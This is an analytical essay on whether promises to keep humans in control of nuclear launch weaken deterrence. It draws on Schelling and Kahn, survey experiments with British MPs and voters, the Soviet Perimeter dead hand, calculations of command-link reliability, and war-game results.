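McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in the 1980s that large arsenals deter simply by existing, provided they can survive an attack. He called this existential deterrence. No government can predict how a nuclear war would go, he reasoned, and even a small chance of losing its cities outweighs most things it could win. Declared policies and fine differences in readiness therefore matter much less than strategists suppose. If Bundy was right, a promise of human control would do little to weaken deterrence of an attack on the American homeland.

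Even if rational leaders would never choose mutual destruction, a crisis could start a war that neither side's leader wants. Both sides put forces on alert, and a false alarm, an officer's panic or a misreading of the enemy could then set off the fighting. Schelling called a threat that relies on this risk "the threat that leaves something to chance". A potential aggressor has to take the risk into account even if it is sure that the president would not deliberately retaliate. If it provokes a crisis and avoids war, it has little reason to think the next crisis will be safer, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next round safer.

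The theory is awkward for supporters of human control because, if the danger of losing control makes some threats believable, better control might make them less so. Schelling accepted a version of this point. Discussing a threat that carried only a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, he wrote that "it may degrade the threat to put too much safety in it".

The political scientist Robert Powell doubted that chance could make a nuclear threat credible. Even after an accident, he argued, someone must take an irrational step before there is a nuclear war, and if nobody plausibly would, nothing has been left to chance. Pauly and McDermott discuss his objection in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). They agree that people still have a choice after an accident, but they think those people are unpredictable. Leaders may panic, lash out after a humiliation or act on a false report, and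 each side knows this about the other.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is one example. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. There were also several false warnings of missiles. None of these events started a war by itself, because somebody still had to decide how to respond, and neither leader could be sure what the other would do.

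On this view, the human-decision rule still leaves a good deal to chance, because a president who can refuse may also lose his temper. That seems right but incomplete, and Pauly and McDermott illustrate their theory with historical cases but do not test it. The missile crisis also supports a more reassuring reading, since both leaders stepped back. An adversary who remembers that might conclude that people who have a choice usually step back.

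Credibility also varies with the person in office. *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023), a discussion of their article by the scholarly forum H-Diplo, infers that the success of brinkmanship depends on the character and state of mind of individual leaders. A supporter of automation could reply that a machine would make the same threat under every president. That would be an advantage if a calm president's threats fell below the threshold, but the arithmetic suggests that they would not for an attack on the homeland.

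### The people behind the machine

An automated launch system moves the human choice earlier. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that people have to design the system, switch it on and, if the program allows it, not override it. They also expect that leaders may be reluctant to do so because they would risk escalation and lose personal control. An earlier version of their paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), notes that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave up some control by delegating launch authority in various circumstances. But an officer with that authority can still decline to use it.

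Deciding to retaliate before an attack is different from deciding after one. A president who would never order retaliation might still switch on a machine that would retaliate automatically, because he would only be risking deaths, whereas ordering retaliation would mean killing people for certain. Any commitment works like this, so it is not enough to object that a human has to switch the machine on.

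If the president can override an automated launch system, he can still refuse to retaliate, and the original doubt about the threat returns. Without an override, a false alarm could start a nuclear war that nobody could prevent. A cautious leader might sensibly announce that there was no override while secretly building one, and the adversary would suspect this. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, staking its reputation on public statements, or giving private assurances. A demonstration could show that the system can launch, but it is hard to see how it could prove that nobody can turn the system off.

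Still, their argument does not need the adversary to be sure. Return to the case of the neighbour's territory, with its threshold of 10%. Assume again a 0.9 chance that American weapons and links survive, and only a 0.05 chance that the president would use them. The threat stands at 4.5% and fails. Now the United States announces an automated launch system, and the adversary puts the chance that it is really switched on, with no override, at *q*. The chance of retaliation becomes

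0.9 × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.05],

which passes 10% once *q* exceeds about 6.5%. A claim that the adversary mostly disbelieved could thus be enough. This is the best case for the commitment argument, and it depends on a weak will to retaliate combined with a threshold that is high but still within reach.

The launch ban and the human-decision rule take away almost none of the credibility that the United States has now, though they close off a possible future source of it. In the same calculation, suppose that an adversary had put the chance of a secret American launch machine at 1%, and that the promise of human control persuaded it that there was none. Its estimate of the chance of retaliation would drop from about 5.4% to 4.5%, and the threat would fail either way.

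### Threats made on behalf of allies

That future source might matter for extended deterrence. Charles de Gaulle, as Schwartz and Horowitz recall in the earlier version of their paper, questioned whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris". Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, treated deterring an attack on the United States and deterring very provocative acts elsewhere as different problems. An American president defending an ally would be risking his own cities with a weaker motive for revenge. The adversary may also want the ally's territory far more than anything it could gain from a nuclear attack on North America. Its estimate of *p* is lower and the threshold is higher, so a loss of credibility that would be harmless when deterring an attack on the United States could be serious when protecting an ally.

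The United States already has ways to bind itself that leave a human in control. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi note that a token force on an ally's soil adds little to its defence, but that its soldiers' deaths would provoke the anger that an attack on foreigners alone might not. Schelling came to see such forces as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the danger of all-out war grows as the enemy advances. Public promises also bind the United States by creating audience costs. The human-decision rule allows all of these measures. It also allows delegating launch authority to officers, although that brings the old danger of an unauthorised launch. Nobody can measure whether these measures make a given threat credible enough to deter, but anyone who claims that the rule weakens extended deterrence has to show that they fall short and that a machine would make up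 the difference.

A machine would also be badly suited to judging when to retaliate for an attack on an ally. A sensor can detect a detonation over an American city fairly clearly, but an attack on an ally might begin with sabotage, a blockade or soldiers without insignia. Kahn recognized this difficulty in 1960, when he imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" for lesser provocations. Washington would feed its computer information about world affairs and publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and the machine would blow up the world if Moscow committed any of them. Kahn expected Moscow to rush to build its own machine and publish its own list. Each list would probably begin by forbidding the other side to have such a machine, and neither government would be able to back down.

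An adversary could also learn from a published list what it could get away with. Schelling thought the risk of a crisis getting out of hand could deter acts that no deliberate threat covered, because nobody had drawn the line in advance. A machine with a vague trigger might preserve some of that uncertainty, but it would be more likely to fire when nobody had attacked.

The machine would also bind the president least firmly where he has the strongest reasons to back out. An invasion of an ally could follow weeks of visible preparation, which would give a president who regretted the commitment plenty of time to turn the machine off. In a sudden attack on Washington, he might die before he could do so, which makes the commitment firmest against an attack on the homeland, where the threat is already credible enough.

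It is unclear whether any ally would want such protection. Kahn thought that neither NATO nor the United States would spend billions to give a few people the power of his doomsday machine, even if humans could reliably control it. He was judging a more extreme device, but some of the reasons also apply here. An ally near the front would be a likely target in a war that began with a software error, and it would lose the chance to argue for restraint or a ceasefire before a launch. When de Gaulle doubted Washington, he built up a French nuclear force under a French president. Britain and France have since joined the United States in promising human control.

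However, a non-nuclear ally that feared abandonment more than accidental war, and thought the sitting president unreliable, might welcome a guarantee that he could not withdraw. No allied government is publicly known to have asked for one, but this is weak evidence that none wants one, because governments discuss such things in private. Poland and the Baltic states have repeatedly asked in public for American troops on their territory.

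## How British legislators and voters responded to automated nuclear threats

No state is publicly known to have tried to coerce a rival by announcing that a machine would launch its nuclear weapons, so there is no known historical evidence on whether people would find such a threat more believable than an ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments, two on the British public and one on members of Parliament (MPs). The public found the automated threat more believable than an ordinary one, while MPs did not, though somewhat fewer MPs were willing to defy it.

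### The scenario

The story is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has a treaty commitment to help defend. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

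In one version of what came next, Putin kept control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the other, he announced that Russian AI systems would launch them automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on.

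Respondents then estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose Britain joining in the use of missiles or strike aircraft, which measured whether the threat worked. Finally, they estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO held back.

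In September 2023 Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 800 people through the survey company Prolific, which matched them to the census on sex, age and ethnicity. About half read each version. The automated one said that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". This strong wording could have exaggerated the effect, since a real system might well have an override. For the second study, in February 2024, they recruited about 1,060 people and removed that sentence, along with its counterpart saying that Putin would decide.

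The third study used the milder wording on 117 MPs, whom the polling company YouGov surveyed in October 2024. The sample resembled the House of Commons fairly closely, with Labour MPs making up 67% of the sample and 61% of the House. Because the sample was small, Schwartz and Horowitz had each MP read both versions, in random order, and compared the two answers. This makes small effects easier to detect because differences between MPs no longer affect the comparison. An MP who reads both versions may guess what the researchers expect, or may repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent, but Schwartz and Horowitz cite methodological studies that found both problems to be minor.

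### What automation changed

The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat Putin controlled. A difference is "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty.

| Sample | Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | Support for crossing it | Chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Significantly lower | Over 13 points higher |
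| About 1,060 members of the public | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly | Significantly higher |
| 117 MPs | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant | About 9 points lower | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

The effect on public belief is the most reliable of these results because it held when the wording changed. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a magazine article about the research, puts the increase at "over 13 percentage points". The article mentions a sample of over 1,000, so the number may come from the second study.

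It is less certain whether automating the threat changed what the public wanted Britain to do. In the first study, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing the red line when a machine controlled the launch, compared with 10.9% when Putin did. The second study, which had more respondents and milder wording, found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Even in the first study, 42% to 47% of respondents supported crossing the line, depending on the version.

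Schwartz and Horowitz had expected an automated threat to hurt Russia politically by making the British more hostile to it and more supportive of military spending. They found that automation made no significant difference to either. Their explanation is that any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people so much that automation could add little to their alarm.

Schwartz and Horowitz report in an earlier version of the paper that respondents read a vague warning from Putin, which did not mention nuclear weapons, before reading either nuclear threat. After the vague warning, 35% of the public in the first study thought Russia was more likely than not to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit nuclear threat, 56% did. Putin could therefore gain a good deal of credibility just by saying what he would do, without automating the decision.

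The MPs' estimates barely changed when a machine took control. Although the sample included only 117 MPs, the study detected a rise of about 4 points between the vague warning and the explicit threat under Putin's control. It would therefore probably have detected an effect close to the 12 points found among the public.

The most striking result, a 9-point fall in MPs' support for crossing the line, is less impressive than it first appears. Nine per cent of 117 is 10 or 11 people, and the figure depends on sorting the answers into support and everything else. On the full seven-point scale, the average shifted towards opposition by 0.18 points, about 3% of the scale's length. Making the vague warning explicit had shifted the average by 0.39 points.

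The statistical evidence is not strong either. In the published article, the probability that chance would produce the 9-point fall is about 0.02 (0.01 in the earlier version), and the probability for the shift on the full scale is about 0.04. Each result would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 on its own. But the study compared the two threats on three outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one difference would appear by chance. A common correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.017, which leaves the 9-point fall borderline and the shift on the full scale not significant. The second public study used the same wording and found no significant effect on support, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this one.

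### Why MPs might yield to a threat they believed no more

If the effect is real, it is odd, because Schwartz and Horowitz had argued that automation would work by making threats more credible, but among MPs it seems to have worked without doing so.

One of Schwartz and Horowitz's explanations is uncertainty. Automated launch is new, and nobody can bargain with a computer as they might with Putin. MPs may have made the same best guess for both threats but felt less sure of their guess about the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God even if he probably does not exist, because the possible loss from being wrong is infinite.

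The comparison with Pascal doesn't quite work, because MPs put the chance of nuclear use at almost 40% in both versions, so anyone reasoning like him would have backed down from Putin's own threat too. Being less sure of an estimate also makes no difference to someone who simply weighs gains against losses. An MP who is certain that the chance is 39% expects the same average loss as one who thinks it equally likely to be 9% or 69%. The explanation also has to assume that MPs dislike unknown odds more than known ones. Many people do, but the survey did not test whether this was the reason.

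MPs may instead have thought about how bad a nuclear strike would be. The question concerned only the chance of at least one weapon being used. A leader who has fired one weapon can stop and negotiate, and an MP might doubt that a machine would. In the terms used earlier, *p* would stay the same while the expected loss *L* went up. This fits the point about bargaining with computers, though Schwartz and Horowitz do not make this argument and asked no question that could confirm it.

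Their other explanation is that an MP who wanted to back down might find it easier to defend the choice to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to one more threat from Putin. If so, automation gave MPs an excuse to back down without making the threat more credible. That excuse would presumably matter less to a leader who does not answer to voters.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could help the side making the threat, because a frightened opponent may back down. But backing down is only worthwhile if it makes a nuclear strike less likely, so the opponent has less reason to do it if a machine might fire anyway.

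With Putin in control, MPs on average put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% if NATO crossed the line and the chance of accidental use at 26.3% if it did not, so holding back seemed to reduce the danger by about 12 points. With the machine in control, the figures were 39.1% and 28.2%, a reduction of about 11 points. In the first public study, automation raised both estimates by similar amounts, so the benefit of holding back hardly changed there either. This rough comparison suggests that automation made the situation look more dangerous to the public but did not make compliance more attractive to the public or MPs.

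This is only a rough check, because Schwartz and Horowitz did not design the questions to be subtracted from one another. A respondent may also have thought that backing down would end the crisis and lead Russia to switch the system off, in which case fear of an accident would be a good reason to give in.

### What follows for American promises

A government that promises never to automate its nuclear threats would lose the 12 points of credibility that automation added among the public only if it had an automated system, or if its adversaries were sure that it did. The United States is not known to have one, so its threats today resemble the version in which Putin decides, and a promise of human control would not change that.

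None of the three studies tested whether promising human control makes a government's threats less credible, which would require comparing a government that makes this promise with one that says nothing about it. The closest comparison is between the two public studies, which used different wording. In the first, the non-automated version stated that Putin would make the final decision, and in the second it left this out. Most respondents in both studies thought he would carry out his explicit threats. This doesn't suggest that mentioning human control ruins a threat, but it is very weak evidence, because the two groups answered five months apart and a sentence in a survey is not a public commitment.

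The type of threat also matters. Putin was threatening to use nuclear weapons first, to keep territory he had just seized, against an alliance that could retaliate in kind. There were good reasons to doubt him, so automation could make his threat more believable. An American threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on American cities is much more credible to begin with. In the earlier illustration, a 1% chance of retaliation was enough to deter such an attack. The MPs put the chance that Putin would carry out his far less plausible threat at almost 40%. If an adversary's estimate of the chance of American retaliation is anywhere near that high, another 12 percentage points would not change its decision.

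The results are more relevant to extended deterrence. A president who threatened to use nuclear weapons if Russia invaded Estonia would, like Putin in the story, be threatening to answer a conventional attack with a nuclear one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might make threats of this kind more credible, including nuclear threats against major cyberattacks, but they leave the question to future research. Their public results give some support to the view that a launch ban removes a way to make threats in defense of allies more credible. The MPs' answers count against that view, since they did not find the automated threat more credible.

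It is hard to say whether an American version would work better or worse. Britain's commitment to Estonia gave respondents a strong reason to defy Putin, and a Russian leader facing an American threat before invading might find it easier to hold back. But Russia has made nuclear threats before, and the Soviet Union built the Perimeter launch system, so respondents may have found an automated Russian launch easier to imagine than an American one.

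The experiments also removed a doubt that any real adversary would have, because every respondent who read the automated version learned from intelligence agencies that the system was on. If the effect shrinks in proportion to that doubt, an adversary that saw a one-in-five chance that an American system was active would raise its estimate by about 2.5 points rather than 12.3. In their magazine article, Schwartz and Horowitz say their results suggest that a "reasonable non-zero probability" of automation might be enough to make an opponent consider backing down. The experiments are not evidence for this claim, because they never varied how sure respondents were, but it is plausible, and the previous section's arithmetic shows how it could be true in some cases. The journal article lists the role of uncertainty as a subject for later work.

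The experiments, like the commitment argument they test, concern only the launch ban and the human-decision rule, so they provide no evidence about bans on AI in advice or warning. In the earlier version of their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz propose studying different degrees of automation, including early warning and targeting, which would begin to fill this gap.

The findings are more directly useful for the United States as a target of such threats. They suggest that a government willing to take the risk might gain some leverage over a NATO country by automating its own launch decision. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries to prepare for such threats. Even a modest advantage for an aggressor gives Washington a reason to want other nuclear powers to accept a ban on automated launch, whether or not it wants to be bound by one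 itself.

### The missing respondents

British voters can stand in for leaders in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang only if people everywhere react to automated threats in much the same way. Schwartz and Horowitz defend the use of public samples by citing a review of 162 pairs of experiments on elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups responded in the same direction in over 98% of cases, and the effects were similar in size in almost 90%. In Schwartz and Horowitz's own research, however, MPs differed from the public on the credibility of the threat and the risk of accidents. They suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better and have more trust in the testing a state would do before activating such a system. National leaders probably have more in common with MPs than with a cross-section of adults, so the MPs' answers deserve more weight than their small number might suggest.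 But MPs are still a poor substitute for a leader who has nuclear advisers and intelligence reports.

Nobody appears to have published a replication, or any experiment on automated nuclear threats with American, Chinese or Russian respondents. The closest studies measured whether Russians approved of their own country using nuclear weapons. In *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* (2023), Smetana and Onderco gave a representative sample of Russians a scenario in which Moscow, at war with NATO in the Baltics, considered a limited nuclear strike to avoid defeat. The respondents were much more averse to nuclear strikes than to conventional ones. A follow-up after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine found that opinion had stayed stable, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*. Neither study tested whether Russians believed American threats, or whether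 it would matter to them who or what controlled the launch.

Existing experiments on autonomous weapons more generally rely almost entirely on American respondents and often involve attacks on terrorists, as Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out. They show when Americans would accept such weapons but provide little evidence about whether a foreign government would fear them.

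The Russian surveys show that a better test is possible. Researchers could present Russian respondents with two American threats, one to retaliate for a nuclear attack and one to defend an ally. Some respondents would read that Washington had promised to keep a human in control, some that it had said nothing, and some that it was rumoured to have an automated system. Comparing how credible the first two groups found the threats would show how much the promise reduces credibility, at least among the Russian public.

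## Whether retaliation is assured without automated launch

An adversary that is sure the president would retaliate might still attack if it thought it could stop him. Retaliation requires that enough weapons survive the attack, that someone with the authority to use them survives and decides to do so, and that the order reaches the crews.

The main benefit of an automated launch system is that it could launch a retaliatory strike even if every leader were dead. It does not protect missiles or submarines, so the case for one is strongest if an attack is likely to kill the leaders but leave the weapons, and some way of sending them orders, intact.

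### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin made the best-known argument for an American automated launch system. Both had taught nuclear command and strategy to Air Force officers.

Lowther and McGiffin begin with how quickly an attack could arrive. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut this to half an hour or less, and Lowther and McGiffin expect newer weapons to cut it further. They quote a RAND Corporation engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Slower cruise missiles can fly low and take roundabout routes that radar may miss. A Russian company markets a launcher for them that looks like a shipping container. An adversary could use such missiles to destroy parts of the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system before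 its main attack.

Their next premise is that the American system may be too slow to respond before a missile lands. Detecting the attack, deciding on a response and sending the order could take longer than the missile's flight, and confusion could then paralyse whoever is left. An adversary that expected this might think a surprise attack worth the risk.

Lowther and McGiffin consider three ways out besides automation:

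- **Riding out the attack.** The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike and retaliate later, such as missiles on trucks and trains. They object that this would mean rewriting the modernisation plan and accepting many American deaths, possibly including the country's leaders.
- **Striking first.** The president could attack when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to. They call this antithetical to American values, though perhaps better than the destruction of American society.
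- **Equal danger.** The United States could put missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that they had as little time as Washington and agreed to arms control. This fails if one nuclear power refuses.

Their fourth option is automation. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and order the launch. This would break both the launch ban and the human-decision rule.

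Lowther and McGiffin are more tentative than their title, writing that the United States "may need" such a system and admitting that AI often fails and cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars. They care more that Washington takes the loss of decision time seriously than about which option it picks. Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue".

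### Why submarines at sea can wait

Lowther and McGiffin are right that some attacks would leave very little time, but those attacks threaten the president more than the nuclear forces. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes. From a ship or submarine in the Atlantic, it could reach Washington within that time, but not the missile silos on the northern plains. Hypersonic glide vehicles reach farther because they ride on intercontinental missiles, but for the same reason they don't arrive much sooner than ordinary warheads. Their main advantage is manoeuvrability, which hides their targets until late in the flight.

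The bigger problem is the inference that the United States may be unable to retaliate because the president may not have time to respond before impact. This is true only of weapons that the attack would destroy, such as missiles in silos, bombers on the ground and submarines in port. Submarines at sea will probably survive, and their crews can wait hours or days for an order. Lowther and McGiffin mention American submarines only as possible carriers of a new cruise missile. They treat the ability to absorb an attack and then retaliate as something the United States would have to build, although the country already has much of that ability.

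They could answer that submarines can't retaliate if nobody is left to give the order. This danger, known as decapitation, is their strongest argument. But if the president is killed, the authority to launch passes to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. A surprise attack on Washington could kill several of them at once. The survivors would have to find out who was now president, and that person would have to reach a working communications link and prove his or her identity. This could easily take longer than six minutes, but submarines at sea could wait for the order.

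The airborne command posts are a further safeguard if the centres on the ground are destroyed, but an aircraft on the ground has to take off before the missiles land. The procedures for passing authority to the officer aboard are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well they would work. An adversary planning a decapitation strike presumably cannot judge this either, and it would risk losing its own cities if the procedures worked.

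A government can also prepare its decision in advance without a machine. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander still has to open the letter and act on it, so the practice is compatible with the human-decision rule. But the crew must be able to launch without hearing from anyone, which makes an unauthorised launch easier. This is another case of the always/never dilemma, which also applies to automated launch.

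### How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

The Soviet Union did build a dead hand. Much of what the public knows about it comes from former Soviet officers and from the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who described the system in *Wired* in 2009. One of his sources, Valery Yarynich, had helped to build it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* and other accounts give roughly this sequence:

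1. In a crisis, senior officials switched the system on.
2. It began checking seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions.
3. If it found them, it tried to contact the political and military leadership.
4. If nobody answered, it passed the authority to launch to duty officers in a hidden bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. Once someone gave the order, special rockets flew across the country and broadcast it by radio to the surviving nuclear missiles, in case the attack had cut the links on the ground.

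The Soviet system required a crisis, signs of actual explosions and silence from Moscow, so a false radar track would not have been enough to set it off. It could have made Soviet leaders less hasty, because a leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real. The American system that Lowther and McGiffin describe would have the opposite effect, because it would select a response while the missiles were still in the air, when the evidence of an attack is weaker.

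Accounts of the last two steps differ. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, describes a single man with a launch button. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers and adds that the missiles would have left their silos "even if their crews were dust". Lowther and McGiffin quote a book by David Hoffman that calls the system "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order, but ABC News reports that it was not totally automatic. These descriptions may be compatible if the officers in the bunker had to act but everything after that was automatic.

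*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that specialists also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. Beudot says it became operational in 1985. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed its existence in 2011, and one of his predecessors, Viktor Yesin, has described it as improved and working. Both had reason to say so whether or not it was true, because a dead hand deters only if adversaries believe in it.

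If an officer in the bunker had to decide, Perimeter would have satisfied both the launch ban and the human-decision rule. Its designers would then have kept a person in the system even though they had more reason than the Americans to leave one out. It is doubtful that the officer had much choice, though, since he would have known that bombs were going off and that contact with Moscow had been lost, and he had presumably been trained to launch.

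The Soviet Union had more to fear from a first strike than the United States did. It kept most of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles and a smaller share of its missile submarines at sea than the United States did. From late 1983, American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Soviet communications were also weak at first. Podvig (2025) describes an arrangement in which the General Staff sent launch orders to missile units over the general-purpose military network.

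The Soviets may also have had a political reason to build Perimeter. Horowitz argues that autocratic governments may prefer machines because they often distrust their own officers. A Soviet leader who worried about decapitation could have authorized distant commanders in advance to launch, as American presidents did at times during the Cold War, but he would then have had to trust them every day. Perimeter gave officers that authority only after communication from the leadership had stopped.

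An American copy would mostly duplicate safeguards the United States already has. The command rockets are the part most worth copying, because they provide another way to transmit an order. They don't require an automated decision, and neither the launch ban nor the human-decision rule would forbid them.

### The chance that retaliation goes ahead

A rough calculation shows how much an automated decision could add. Suppose, for illustration, that five American submarines are at sea and each has a 0.8 chance of surviving a surprise attack. Suppose also that there are three routes for sending an order, each with a 0.7 chance of working, and that the chance that someone with authority survives and gives the order is 0.95.

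An attacker would have to destroy all five submarines, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or 0.0003. All three routes fail with a chance of 0.3³, or 0.027. The chance that at least one submarine survives and receives an order is therefore

0.9997 × 0.973 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92.

A machine that made the decision certain would replace 0.95 with 1 and raise the result to about 0.97.

These five points are worth having, but there are other ways to get some of them. Adding a fourth route as good as the others would raise the original figure to 0.94. The best improvement depends on which condition is weakest. If each route had only an even chance of working, the figure would start at 0.83. A machine would raise it to 0.87, while a fourth route would raise it to 0.89 and leave the decision to a human.

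The calculation assumes that one surviving submarine is enough. If retaliation required three, the chance would fall from 0.92 to 0.87. But the calculation also assumes that each route has only one chance to work. Submarines can wait, and in that time a technician may repair a link or another aircraft may take off, so an order is more likely to arrive within a day than within ten minutes.

An attacker is unlikely to care about the difference between 0.92 and 0.97, since a 1% chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack on the American homeland in the earlier example.

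### When one failure disables every backup

The calculation assumes that the backups fail independently, which is often false. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere can disrupt many electronic systems at once, and a flaw in a shared part can disable every system that uses it.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a single cause knocks out all three routes. The chance that at least one works then falls from 0.973 to 0.876, and the chance of retaliation falls from 0.92 to 0.83. Automating the decision would raise the chance of retaliation only to about 0.88. The shared weakness reduces that chance by nine percentage points, nearly twice what automation added when the routes were independent. The risk of a shared failure may be higher than one in ten, because an adversary that knew of the weakness would time its attack to exploit it.

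Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, examines where shared weaknesses might lie. Variety protects the communication links fairly well, because an attacker would need a different method for each. To interfere with a radio relay, an attacker must be within range and usually must break the encryption. Satellite links are easier to jam because their ground stations can be stationary. Attacking cables requires physical access, which is hard to get on American soil.

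Different weapons and communications links may contain the same kind of computer chip or rely on the same navigation satellites. Planting a flaw in the chip supply would take years and might never work. Schneider still considers this the most dangerous kind of cyberattack on weapons, because a state that succeeded might feel confident enough to risk a first strike.

The command centres are another weak point. They are few and have few connections, partly to prevent unauthorised launches. Schneider's safest remedy is to build overlapping centres. Defending the existing ones is cheaper, but nobody can prove that the defence will hold.

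AI could either strengthen or weaken these links. If software that routes messages around damage raised each route's chance of working from 0.7 to 0.8, the chance of retaliation would rise from 0.92 to 0.94. But if all three routes depended on the same software, a 2% chance of it bringing them all down would cancel the gain. A full ban would remove both the risk and the benefit. Keeping one or two routes free of the software would preserve most of the benefit with much less risk.

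The launch ban and the human-decision rule leave all of these repairs open, including extra command centres, aircraft and radio links.

### How players reacted to a vulnerable command system

Leaders who believe that an enemy can cut their communications with their nuclear forces might be tempted to automate launch. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied such fears in a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran it at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

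Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which had a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams discussed each crisis and wrote a plan.

The researchers randomly split the teams into four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that could probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Another was told that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. In the third group both were true, and in the fourth neither was.

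| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Fear of losing their own weapons did not drive teams to use them first. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted their weapons would work at all. That is reassuring about pre-emptive strikes but bad for deterrence, because a government that doubts it can retaliate may give way.

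Many vulnerable teams, however, looked for a way to retaliate without their command system, some by delegating the authority to launch and others by automating it. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate for a nuclear attack or for a successful attack on the command system, and told the neighbour it had done so. A third wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, would launch automatically if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. At least one player instead saw a reason to return to analogue equipment.

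Schneider and colleagues illustrate these choices with extracts from the plans, so the game is better evidence that people can be tempted to automate than of how often they would be. The researchers also deliberately made the threat extreme, describing a cyber weapon that was very likely to work and a vulnerability that nobody knew how to fix. They consider such a weapon unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised command system with very few backups. The game therefore shows what people may do when they think one attack can cut every link, but it is not evidence that American links are that fragile. Nobody played the neighbour, so no team found out whether its dead hand would deter an attack or start a war by mistake.

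How teams behaved as attackers matters at least as much for deterrence. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92% of those that also had the vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without such a weapon still wrote one into their plans. Forty-three teams described a campaign against the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its command system.

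An adversary may thus attack the United States because it overestimates its chance of cutting the links. Visible backups would make that mistake less likely. An announced dead hand might also deter such an attack, as some teams hoped, but it would do so by making a failure of the command system more likely to end in a launch, which makes it a poor choice against an enemy that might already be tampering with the system.

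The results are a reason for supporters of the launch ban to be careful with the full ban. If removing AI from cyber defence made the links easier to attack, a frightened president would have more reason to delegate launch authority, or to abandon the promise of human control and automate launch.

### Whether AI could find the submarines

The argument for waiting depends on submarines staying hidden. Horowitz, who also co-wrote the experiments on British legislators, explains that an adversary could place sensors and underwater drones in narrow passages, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use machine learning to pick out a submarine's faint traces. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research has also worked on this, in a project that collected data about the oceans and sought to train software to track submarines better than people can. Horowitz warns that a country that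 lost confidence in its submarines might feel pressure to strike first.

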